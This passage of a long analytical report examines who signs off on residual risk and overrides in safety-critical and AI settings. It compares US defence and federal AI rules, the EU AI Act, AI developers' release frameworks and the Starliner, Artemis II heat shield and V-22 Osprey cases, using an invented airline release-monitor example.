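The directive exempts many weapons from review by these officials: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. The exemption for defensive systems resembles the release monitor's automatic holds, because in both cases human approval would come too late. But unlike a hold, a defensive weapon can kill someone by mistake, so the people who approve its routine use need to limit where and when it may fire.

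The senior review covers a type of weapon, so it is closest to a standing acceptance. Commanders and operators remain responsible for each use, and the ordinary defence table still determines who accepts the equipment's safety risks.

The organisation around the directive has changed more recently. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the department adopted a strategy in January that prioritises speed and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. The chief digital and AI officer, who oversees the responsible use of AI, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department had the officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. That under secretary now supervises the department's drive to adopt AI and also helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

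The department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026. Most probably fall outside the senior weapons review, because they include uses such as image analysis and AI agents. For these, the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO recommended that the officer define roles in the forum where these bodies resolve disputes over responsible AI, and how often it should meet. Without defined roles, the forum is poorly suited to handling an objection to a system that is about to enter service.

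Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI in general, from design to disposal. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its use of AI. Risk owners pass a risk to someone more senior if it exceeds their authority.

For AI on a military aircraft, this adds an AI risk owner to the existing duty holders. A duty holder answers for the risk to life from flying, while the owner of an AI risk may have to answer for other harms, such as unfair treatment or an action that nobody can explain. Different people can hold the two roles, so an override might need both to agree, and the ministry would have to decide in advance what happens if only one does.

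### Acceptable risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses language close to that of system safety. Providers of high-risk AI, the companies that develop it or sell it under their name, must run a risk management process. Their precautions must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The requirement on overall risk prevents a provider from passing simply by dividing a large risk into many small hazards.

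The Act does not specify who must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider must have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and it could use this to name an official who accepts risk. The only signature the Act clearly requires is on the declaration of conformity, which gives the signer's name and function and which the provider keeps for ten years. The declaration certifies that the system meets the legal requirements, but the signer may never have considered whether a particular remaining risk was worth taking.

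The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must design the system so that these people can stop it, and can decide in a particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This wording covers both kinds of override, so a person who disregards an alarm and carries on has the same legal backing as one who presses the stop button, and neither has to sign an acceptance of risk.

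The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Their confirmation approves a single action, and requiring separate confirmations helps prevent the second person from merely endorsing the first one's view. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

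These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Separate duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter deals with *systemic risks*, such as help with building biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. A developer must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, with a safety margin. It may proceed with developing or releasing a model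 only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

The Code also divides responsibility inside the company. Senior managers own the risks, a committee of the board or a similar body oversees them, another function such as a chief risk officer monitors them, and internal auditors or outside parties provide assurance. This is more specific than the Act's accountability framework, but it does not require one person to sign. A company could comply with a committee decision that left it unclear which of the people present had been persuaded.

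### Release decisions at AI developers

The main AI developers write their own safety frameworks for deciding whether to release a model. A framework typically defines dangerous capabilities and states what safeguards a model needs before release. If tests show that a model has such a capability, the company may not release it under the framework until someone decides that the safeguards are good enough. Releasing the model at that point over an adviser's objection would be an override to proceed, and it could affect millions of users.

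OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is the clearest about who accepts the risk. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final release decision and accepts any residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

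Like the defence arrangement for high risks, this one has a named decision-maker at the top and a separate body that can object. But the chief executive of OpenAI is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, and no one has a role equivalent to the user representative's. The public learns about test results and safeguards from the reports that accompany major models, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing the advisory group's recommendation, so outsiders might not know if the chief executive overruled it.

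Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, to agree that a model's safeguards are sufficient. Before the company releases the model, they must share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. This gives the board time to step in, but the policy does not require its consent.

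Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, put more weight on publication and committed the company to regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. The company also dropped an earlier promise to hold back more capable models on its own if its safeguards were not ready, reasoning that a pause by one developer would achieve little if others carried on. This is the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, which Thompson rejected. The company can reply that it is concerned with the total risk to the world, which its own restraint might not reduce, rather than with who is to blame. Even if that reply succeeds, the signer has lost a firm rule to cite when refusing to sign.

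The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names no individual to make the decision. It allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability only after the "appropriate" corporate governance function finds the model's safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of the bodies involved, including the company's councils on AGI safety and on responsibility and safety. Councils can bring several kinds of expertise to a decision. But the word "appropriate" gives employees very little help in working out whom to approach with a concern, and no information to the public about who decided.

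Governments may be gaining influence over these decisions without making them easier to follow. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported in August on a new US process that could affect how companies develop and use advanced AI. Many details of the process remain confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable where a report would explain how to misuse a model, but naming the official who accepted the risk would rarely do that.

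### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Named person or body | Independent review | Power to refuse | Expiry | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, acceptance | Individual at the lowest appropriate level | Uninvolved reviewer inside the agency | Signer; the reviewer only comments | None stated; periodic reassessment | Inventory omits the signer |
| M-25-21, waiver | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate | None required | Chief AI officer, who can also revoke | Yearly certification | Public summary, with exceptions |
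| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials at each stage | Legal review, testing and staff advice | Each of the three | No fixed term; a second review before fielding | Directive is public; decisions generally are not |
| JSP 936 | Risk owners and a Responsible AI Senior Officer | Depends on the project and its risk | Risk owner or a more senior official | Review over the system's life | Directive is public; decisions generally are not |
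| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | Provider; no post named for accepting risk | Outside assessment for some systems | Provider; overseers can reject an output | None for acceptance; continuous risk management | Public register for many uses, without a risk signer |
| General-Purpose AI Code | Managers, with board-level oversight | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer, under its own criteria | Framework review at least yearly | Reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
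| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive or a designated person | Internal Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive; the board can reverse | None stated for a release | Test results and safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review; outside review in some cases | Either of the two | None stated for a release; regular risk reports | Risk reports, with redactions |
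| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Appropriate" governance function | Internal review of the safety case | The governance function | None stated for a release | Framework and model reports |

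## Giving the signer evidence, independent review and dissent

Most of the rules above give more detail about who signs than about what that person must see first. The FAA's policy is an exception.

### The acceptance file

The FAA requires the responsible office to document its assessment of the most serious safety issues under a long list of headings. The table shows the main headings, filled in for an invented case. In this case, the release monitor has held an aircraft because pressure from its left fuel pump dropped briefly during the last flight, and a manager wants to release the aircraft without an inspection.

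| FAA heading | Entry for the held aircraft |
|---|---|
| Who did the analysis, and in what role | The maintenance engineer on duty |
| The hazard and how it came to light | A failing fuel pump; the monitor's hold |
| Data on related incidents | 40 earlier holds for the same reason, 6 with a real fault |
| Basis for each estimate | Inspection records for the 6 in 40; engineering analysis for one fatal accident in 1,000 faulty flights |
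| Assumptions and known limits | This pump behaves like the earlier ones; the true share of real faults could be anywhere from 6% to 30% |
| Precautions considered and proposed | Inspection, rejected because of the delay; a route close to other airports, proposed |
| Residual risk, including any the precautions create | A fatal accident chance of about one in 6,700 if the new route does not help; 20 more minutes in the air |
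| Monitoring plan | A mechanic inspects the pump on arrival and reports the result the same day |

At the invented operator, an average hold has a 5% chance of being right, but a fuel pump hold has a 15% chance. Releasing this aircraft is therefore three times as dangerous as the average override, even though both risks fall in the matrix's remote band.

The entry for assumptions is the easiest to neglect, but the 737 MAX forecast depended heavily on a single assumption about pilots. The FAA also asks for the reasons for each assumption, and for the margin of error if the analysts have calculated one.

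If the residual risk is medium or high, the monitoring plan should specify who will track it, how often, for how long and with what data. It should also set a target, so that someone can later tell whether the prediction was wrong.

The FAA encourages, but does not require, peer review by people with similar expertise who did not do the analysis. None of its headings is for disagreement. If two FAA offices cannot agree, the dispute goes to a committee, and the official who signs may never learn of it.

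### What an AI override adds

An override file also needs the reason for the block, in enough detail for an engineer to check it. A written explanation generated by the monitor may be plausible without matching what triggered the block, so the file should include the sensor readings as well.

The system's record on similar cases is harder to supply, because someone has to decide which cases are similar. The manager could compare this hold with all 400 from the past year, with the 40 for fuel pumps, or with the three on equally cold evenings. A manager in a hurry will be tempted to choose the group with the fewest faults, so the operator should define the groups in advance.

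The record also depends on how mechanics label their results. "No fault found" can mean that a mechanic traced the alarm to a loose sensor, or only that the pump worked normally on the ground. Unexplained alarms need a separate label because some may be intermittent faults that the mechanics missed. If 10 of the year's 380 apparent false alarms were such faults, the share of alarms caused by real faults would be 7.5% instead of 5%.

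The file should also state the model version and show that version's record separately. The signer needs to know if the current version placed only 5 of the 40 fuel pump holds.

Finally, the file should list the alternatives to proceeding and the drawbacks of each. For the held aircraft, the alternatives might be waiting two hours for an inspection, using a spare aircraft or cancelling the flight. A request that compares release only with cancellation makes release look more necessary than it is.

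### Starliner's thrusters

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025. A year later, it published the report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody had been hurt.

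*Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter from NASA's administrator to the agency's staff, describes earlier failures of the thrusters. Ten shut down on the first uncrewed test flight in 2019, after a timing error made them fire too often, and three shut down on the second in 2022. The investigations often stopped at the immediate cause, which they sometimes got wrong, or accepted the failure as an unexplained anomaly.

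Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA still accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight. The investigators concluded that it had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and had mischaracterised the severity of the risk.

The formal step took place, but the people taking it did not know why thrusters had failed, so they could not judge how likely another failure was. Losing several thrusters together is unlikely if they fail at random, but if heat is the cause, several will tend to fail together when the capsule fires them hard, as it does near the station. All five that failed in 2024 were at the rear of the capsule.

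NASA's contract made the missing evidence harder to get. NASA was buying a transport service, and Boeing led the development. According to the investigation report, quoted in Behind the Black's *NASA on Starliner too much freedom caused the failure*, NASA teams were prohibited from giving feedback during key design phases. A company that buys its release monitor from a supplier could have the same problem. It should secure access to test results and version histories in the contract, because it will have little leverage to get them when it needs them for an acceptance file.

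Pressure to launch made it harder to wait for better evidence. NASA had scheduled more than 30 launch attempts for the crewed flight. The programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses told investigators that managers in the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office in charge, could succeed only if Starliner launched.

### Two months of argument

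While Starliner was docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing handled the decision. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces an extract in which they describe a "posture of risk acceptance" among the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing, who kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. Many colleagues thought this premature. Some saw the leaders' presentations as lobbying, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

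Some interviewees suspected that experience with the space shuttle had influenced the leaders. A shuttle crew often had no other way home, so managers had to accept the risk of returning in the shuttle. Starliner's crew, however, could wait at the station for a seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

It was also unclear who would decide. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the finding that the roles of the crew programme, the station programme and Boeing overlapped. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, describes a meeting that Boeing convened to assess the data, after which a NASA board asked for more analysis. The panel could not tell how the two bodies were related. Meetings had no published agenda, so people felt obliged to attend all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one.

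Overall, the panel judged NASA much more favorably than the investigators did. It praised NASA for a strong safety culture, found that its technical experts had "an appropriate voice", and wrote that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe. But some participants told the investigators that they had felt obliged to prove Starliner unsafe.

Both accounts may be accurate for different parts of the summer. The panel observed formal reviews, where each organisation took a turn to speak, and the investigators noted that discussions improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key personnel. The interviews are probably better evidence for the early weeks because they cover the working meetings. The investigators finished their report in November 2025, before Isaacman took office. The timing matters because readers might distrust his harsh summary, given that he has flown twice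 on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor.

### Bringing the capsule home empty

On 24 August 2024, NASA decided that Starliner would return without its crew. The decision was close. Ken Bowersox, the associate administrator who chaired the review, had thought until the last week that the astronauts might come home in the capsule.

By August, NASA knew more about the thrusters than it had when it accepted the risk before launch. Ground tests had shown that a Teflon part swelled when it overheated and blocked the flow of propellant. But engineers still could not predict how much firing would cause another failure. NASA judged the evidence insufficient, and the crew programme's manager, Steve Stich, explained that a crewed return needed "a higher level of certainty", according to NASA.

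The reviewers came from well outside the programme. According to Bowersox, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024), the review polled organisations including the crew and station programmes, the astronauts' flight operations directorate, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, three technical authorities and the directors of four field centres. All of them favoured returning the capsule without a crew. Boeing had publicly said it was confident in the capsule three weeks earlier, and its programme manager told his team that this was not the decision they had hoped for.

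The independent reviewers probably contributed to the difference, since the investigators found that people above the programme had to intervene to get more data analysis before the decision. But NASA had also held readiness reviews before the launch, so having a review was not enough. Refusing also had less serious consequences by August. In June, it would have delayed an already late programme again. In August, the astronauts had a safe place to wait and another spacecraft to bring them home, and the parts of the test that needed a crew aboard were complete.

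Starliner landed safely in September, but one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. According to the investigators, losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. NASA had waived the requirement for extra backups on those thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it. The safety panel had been unable to establish how that happened, which a complete acceptance file would have shown.

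### Technical authority and formal dissent

NASA set up its technical authorities after the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 and the accident investigators recommended taking control of technical requirements and waivers away from the shuttle programme. It has one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. Their staff work alongside a programme but report through a separate chain with separate funding, so they do not depend on the programme manager for their jobs.

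NASA's management rules for spaceflight programmes, NPR 7120.5, divide the decision about residual risk among several people. The programme manager accepts the risk. The relevant technical authority must formally concur on the technical merits and, if people could be hurt, agree that the risk is acceptable. The people who will take the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must consent.

At NASA, any team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a *formal dissent*. If there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. Managers must record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far up as the administrator. Before a crewed launch or return, officials present and reconcile any formal dissents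 at the flight readiness review, according to the agency.

A dissent does not automatically block the decision. Managers should resolve it before acting whenever possible, but a programme manager can proceed at risk in the meantime after informing more senior officials. This prevents one person from halting a programme indefinitely, but the programme may already have acted by the time a dissenter is shown to be right.

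In the Starliner case, formal dissent was possible only once there was a decision to contest, so it did not help people who were discouraged from speaking earlier. In The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials said there had been no formal dissents by mid-August because there was no decision yet to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said he was trying to combat "organizational silence", and most people he asked wanted more data. But the leaders' readiness to bring the crew home had already discouraged some colleagues from speaking.

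The safety panel later identified another delay. NASA had not declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while the capsule was in orbit, although doing so would have made it clearer who had authority. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel recommended requiring NASA to make a timely declaration whenever an anomaly affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision not to make a declaration, and that the programme at first investigated itself.

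### The Artemis II heat shield

People argued openly about NASA's decision to fly astronauts around the Moon behind a suspect heat shield. The Orion capsule's shield had lost many pieces of charred material on the uncrewed Artemis I flight, which returned in December 2022. NASA concluded that the shield material was not porous enough to release the gas that built up inside it during re-entry, according to Moon Monday's summary. The agency kept the same kind of shield for the crewed Artemis II flight and changed the re-entry path to control the heating.

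Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, was the most prominent critic. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he argued that NASA's main analysis tool relied on tests of samples four to six inches wide and could not predict how cracks would spread across a 16.5-foot shield. He also did not expect the new path to help much, because 40% to 45% of the larger missing pieces had come off during the first period of heating, before the phase that NASA blamed. He wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first.

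Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed NASA's investigation. He told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that this was "a deviant heat shield" and not one NASA would want to give its astronauts, but he thought NASA had done enough work to justify the flight. A signer can learn a lot from a supporter who describes the weakness bluntly.

On 8 January 2026, Isaacman invited both men to a meeting with NASA's heat shield experts and let two reporters attend. According to the account reproduced by The Silicon Graybeard (2026), Isaacman made clear at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision to fly. Camarda complained that he was not allowed to present his case and that the independent reviewers did not present theirs. NASA was unusually open in letting a critic question its engineers in front of reporters, but the meeting came too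 late to test the decision.

Camarda also alleged that the independent team's leader told members early on that their report would contain no dissenting opinions. Outsiders can hardly check this, because NASA redacted most of the report. If the allegation is true, the signer lost useful information. Camarda wrote that one member first said he would not fly on the mission and later changed his mind. New evidence may have persuaded him, or he may have grown tired of disagreeing, and a signer would want to know which.

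Four astronauts flew the mission and splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Their safe return alone is weak evidence about who was right. If, for example, the critics had put the chance of losing the crew at one in 20 and NASA had put it at one in 1,000, a safe return would have been 95% likely by the critics' estimate and 99.9% likely by NASA's. Someone who had found the two estimates equally credible before the flight should still give the critics' estimate a 49% chance of being right afterwards.

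The condition of the shield is better evidence, because the two sides had made different predictions about it. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, published before re-entry, Orion's programme manager expected some loss of charred material but much less than on Artemis I. In October, NASA reported nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on the earlier flight (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*). If the new path had left the damage from the first period of heating unchanged, there should have been about 40. The comparison is rough because Camarda's percentage covers only the larger pieces, but the result favours NASA's explanation over his.

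It does not settle his complaint about the analysis tool, since a tool can predict one mild flight correctly and still miss a rare way the shield could fail. It also does not show that dissent was handled well.

An AI operator can learn from its overrides in the same way. A mechanic's inspection at the destination is better evidence than a safe landing. Before departure, the manager should write down what they expect the mechanic to find, so that the inspection also tests the manager's judgement.

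### An independent reviewer

An independent reviewer of an override should understand the equipment, report to someone outside operations and have taken no part in the request. The reviewer should form a view from the readings and records before seeing the manager's recommendation, because people often check less carefully when they know a colleague has already checked. The signer should receive the reviewer's comments unedited, as federal officials should under M-25-21.

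The main cost is keeping a reviewer on duty all 168 hours of the week, which takes about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year. With 20 overrides a year, the invented operator could instead inspect all 20 aircraft for $100,000 and remove most of the risk. A small operator should therefore inspect, or share reviewers with other companies. Dedicated reviewers make more sense where decisions are frequent and no cheap inspection exists, which may be true of a company that runs many AI agents.

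A standing acceptance is different because it doesn't need an immediate decision. A few weeks of an outside specialist's time is a small commitment for a decision that covers 20,000 flights a year.

### A written dissent field

The dissent field should open with the request, before anyone has announced a preference. Each person consulted could agree, object or say they need more information. DeLoach's conversations suggest that the third answer may be the most common, and without it people who are unsure will probably be counted as agreeing. The signer should have to reply to each objection in writing, and the question on the form should be why the aircraft is safe to fly, not whether anyone has shown that it is unsafe.

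The operator must also decide which objections block a release. The captain and the chief pilot can already keep the aircraft on the ground. An objection from a mechanic or the independent reviewer could send the request to a more senior signer, so that the objection has an effect without giving every employee a veto.

This takes time, and some employees will object to everything to protect themselves, so signers learn to skim. Written objections can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so company lawyers may discourage them. And an empty field proves little if people are afraid to use it. According to Camarda, one heat shield expert at NASA was willing to criticise the Artemis II decision on television only after he had retired. Anonymous objections are practical for a standing acceptance that dozens of people have reviewed, but on a night shift of four everyone will know who wrote the comment.

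### A signer who does not own the schedule

Starliner's managers had to both deliver a launch and judge whether it was safe. The invented operator's director of operations, who signs for Serious risks, is in the same position. The chief pilot's concurrence helps, but it would be better if a director of safety with the power to order an inspection signed instead.

Separating the roles is harder for an AI developer whose chief executive accepts the risk of a release, as at OpenAI. The board would have to provide the independence, so it needs to receive the safety advisers' recommendation directly from the advisers.

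A signer with no stake in the schedule may know less about the operation and take longer to decide. Such a signer also has little reason to approve any request, because they would be at fault for a crash but wouldn't bear the consequences of a delay. This bias does little harm for the fuel pump hold, because refusing every such request would cost about $33 million in inspections for each fatal accident prevented, or roughly $220,000 per life if 150 people are on board.

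Excessive caution is more harmful where waiting is also dangerous. If an AI system blocks an urgent security update because it looks suspicious, a signer who refuses to release the update leaves the company's computers open to attack. When the company judges the signer's work, it should review mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals.

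## Setting conditions, expiry dates and a running total

An acceptance of residual risk can be out of date a year later, even if the official who signed it had good evidence, an independent reviewer and no stake in the schedule. The supplier may have changed the model, or an expected repair may have lost its funding. The official should therefore write limits into the acceptance before signing it.

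If the operator wants to keep using the release monitor even though it cannot detect the fuel pump fault, the standing acceptance could contain these terms.

| Term | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4 of the monitor, on one aircraft type, at the current airports | Someone relies on the acceptance for a use that nobody assessed |
| Conditions | Mechanics check the pumps by hand every week | The checks stop but the acceptance continues |
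| End date | 90 days after signature | A temporary risk becomes permanent |
| Triggers for reopening | A pump failure in flight, or two missed checks | New evidence waits until the end date |
| Plan to reduce the risk | The engineering director pays for a corrected version and installs it by day 75 | The official has to renew because nothing has changed |

The plan needs money behind it. Otherwise the official will face the same choice in 90 days with the same options.

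### The Osprey's unresolved risks

The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it, and a Joint Program Office within Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages it. Four crashes between March 2022 and November 2023 killed 20 people. In December 2025, GAO and NAVAIR released separate reviews on the same day, and both found that known risks had stayed unresolved for years.

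GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reported that, since 2010, the programme office had identified 79 assessments of risks from the aircraft and its parts. Two months later, GAO's testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), explained what the office meant by each status.

| Status in June 2025 | Assessments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 19 | The office has identified the risk but not yet analysed it or responded with a precaution |
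| Monitor, specific to the Osprey | 9 | The office is studying trends before it chooses a response |
| Monitor, common to military aviation | 6 | The office has accepted the risk for the life of the programme and watches for trends |
| Closed | 45 | The office has completed its precautions and accepted the residual risk |

A closed risk may therefore still exist, and accepting a risk does not always close it. Bird strikes, for example, are on the monitored list although the office accepted them long ago. The Navy's review also labelled some open risks "controlled", including a sudden loss of engine power during landings in poor visibility, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. A pilot could not tell from these labels whether anyone had signed for a risk. Two separate fields would be clearer, one for whether the repair work is finished and one for who has accepted the remaining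 risk and until when.

Excluding the six general risks, 28 were unresolved. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. The Osprey kept flying throughout, apart from some temporary groundings, so by the FAA's reasoning the military had at least implicitly accepted the risks.

The two reviews each list 28 risks, but the lists are different. GAO's 28 are serious and medium risks, and Air Force Times (2025) reported that the worst outcome of some is only "critical", one class below catastrophic. The Navy's 28 are all potentially catastrophic. Analysts expect 12 of them to occur at least once in a million flight hours. They expect the other 16 less often, and those rate only Medium on the defence matrix. Press coverage that calls all of GAO's 28 catastrophic has confused the two lists.

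### Two faults that the programme knew about

The Osprey had 12 accidents in the military's most serious class between 2020 and 2024. The Navy found that in five of them, a risk already in its database led to a catastrophic outcome because the programme had not sufficiently mitigated it, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*.

One of these risks was a *hard clutch engagement*, in which a clutch slips and then grips again, sending a surge of force through the drive system. The programme first observed it in 2010 and rated it Serious. Engineers redesigned the clutch and updated the simulators, but they did not fully understand the fault. In June 2022 it caused an Osprey to crash in California, killing five Marines. The programme did not limit the flight hours of the part containing the clutch until 2023.

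*V-22 Program Update*, the Navy's testimony to Congress (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026), reports that the fleet has since flown more than 127,000 hours under that limit without another such event. This is encouraging, but a true rate as high as about 24 events per million flight hours could still produce a run of that length. Annual renewal would have given officials about a dozen chances before the crash to ask for such a limit. They might still not have asked, because the engineers had misunderstood the fault.

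The other fault was an impurity in the steel that could make the gears crack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) reported that the problem dated from 2006, but the programme office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. By then a cracked gear had brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan, killing eight people.

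*Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024) found that the defect had caused ten component failures in flight during the decade before the crash. The manufacturer and the programme office had analysed these failures, but nobody had told the pilots about the continuing risk. The crew off Japan flew for 49 minutes after the first warning of metal chips in the gearbox oil. Air Force guidance at the time advised crews to land as soon as practical only after three such warnings.

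NAVAIR's December 2024 risk assessment, which The Air Current obtained, was much closer to a proper acceptance. Crews now had to land as soon as practical after the first warning and stay within 30 minutes of a landing place. Aircraft with newer gearboxes faced extra restrictions, because most of the failures had happened early in a gear's life. Commanders from all three services signed to acknowledge the risk.

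The assessment put the rate of catastrophic failure at up to 7.45 per million flight hours. NAVAIR expected purer steel to reduce the chance of failure by 85%, to about 1.1 per million. That is still just inside the Serious band, where the risk would remain "for the foreseeable future". An end date matters more in such a case because no improvement in the rating will prompt anyone to review the decision.

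How soon the new gears arrive also matters. At the upper estimate, and ignoring any benefit from the restrictions, about 0.75 catastrophic failures are expected per 100,000 flight hours with the old gears, compared with 0.11 with the new ones. NAVAIR expected to finish the upgrades in 2029 for the Air Force and Navy and 2033 for the Marine Corps, according to Defense One (2026). But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026) reports that a general told Congress the plan was to have new gearboxes in every Osprey by 2027.

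The same article gives a delivery rate of 12 gearboxes a month. The three services have 417 Ospreys with two of these gearboxes each, so replacing them all at that rate would take nearly six years. The 2027 date may refer to something less than full replacement, such as lifting the restrictions on the newer gearboxes. An acceptance that lasts "until the gearbox upgrade" would let people choose whichever date suited them, so the official should define the milestone.

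### Why nobody owned the total

The Navy review found that the Osprey's cumulative risk had been growing since the aircraft entered service. Each assessment covered one hazard, and no official had to decide whether the combined risk was acceptable. NAVAIR enforced its standards strictly when it first certified an aircraft but did not regularly review the certification as risks accumulated. It also had no standard limit on accumulated risk or for how quickly a programme should remove it, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025).

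The programme's structure made this harder to correct. The office kept the list of risks, but the three services controlled much of the money and all of the aircraft. The services also had different missions and tolerances for risk. Repairing the whole fleet required each service to contribute money and give up aircraft for a while. Officials told GAO that funding priorities kept shifting.

Other dangers never reached the list. Squadrons had named overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews among their top safety concerns, but the programme office considered these out of scope because the services manage personnel and training. These problems can make a mechanical fault more dangerous, since an inexperienced crew may respond badly to an ambiguous gearbox warning. Nobody was clearly responsible for periodically reviewing the whole situation. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had recommended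 improvements, but nobody had a way to track whether they were made.

Adding up the ratings would have been useful but not enough. If each of the 12 more frequent catastrophic risks occurs at least once in a million flight hours, the fleet should have had about ten catastrophes from them in its 840,000 hours, but the Navy review attributes three to them. The analysts may have been cautious, or some of the risks may have appeared only recently. A running total therefore needs to be checked regularly against what has actually happened. The same risks had produced 71 less serious events in flight, any of which could have been used as a trigger to reopen an assessment.

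### Remedies and objections

The Navy review recommended that officials revalidate the risks every year from January 2025 and brief crews annually on those still open. In January 2026, senior aviation commanders from the three services and the head of NAVAIR began meeting as a Joint V-22 Leadership Forum, which reports to the services' second-in-command officers. The forum gives the people who control the money and aircraft a regular occasion to look at the programme's risks together.

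That is an improvement, but a forum with four leaders could have its own problem of many hands. Dougherty and Walsh did not give a level of total risk at which the forum must restrict flying. They reported that 24 of the review's 32 recommendations were closed by February, whereas GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open in July. The two bodies may be using different tests, since an office can adopt a new process long before an auditor confirms that it works.

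In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, a defence of the aircraft, Laird (2025) objects that GAO made the Osprey look unusually dangerous by concentrating on two bad years. Between 2015 and 2024, the Marine Corps version's rate of the most serious accidents was about 2.56 per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67. Laird blames rising accident rates across several fleets on poor funding and too little training. He also argues that the Osprey's speed saves lives by getting troops out of danger sooner, a benefit GAO left out.

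GAO also included the next most serious class of accidents and compared the Osprey with other aircraft. On that measure, the Air Force version had the highest accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of nine years. The Air Force has only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate considerably, but ranking highest in five years out of nine is hard to attribute to chance. GAO agrees with Laird that training and maintenance matter, and it criticised the programme for leaving them out of its risk process.

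His point about saving lives is a good reason to accept a higher risk, and an acceptance should record it. But it does not explain why serious risks went unresolved for a decade. An aircraft with an average accident record can still carry risks that nobody has properly decided to accept.

### Renewals that became routine

Regular renewal does not help if the official renews automatically. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA repeatedly waived a formal restriction.

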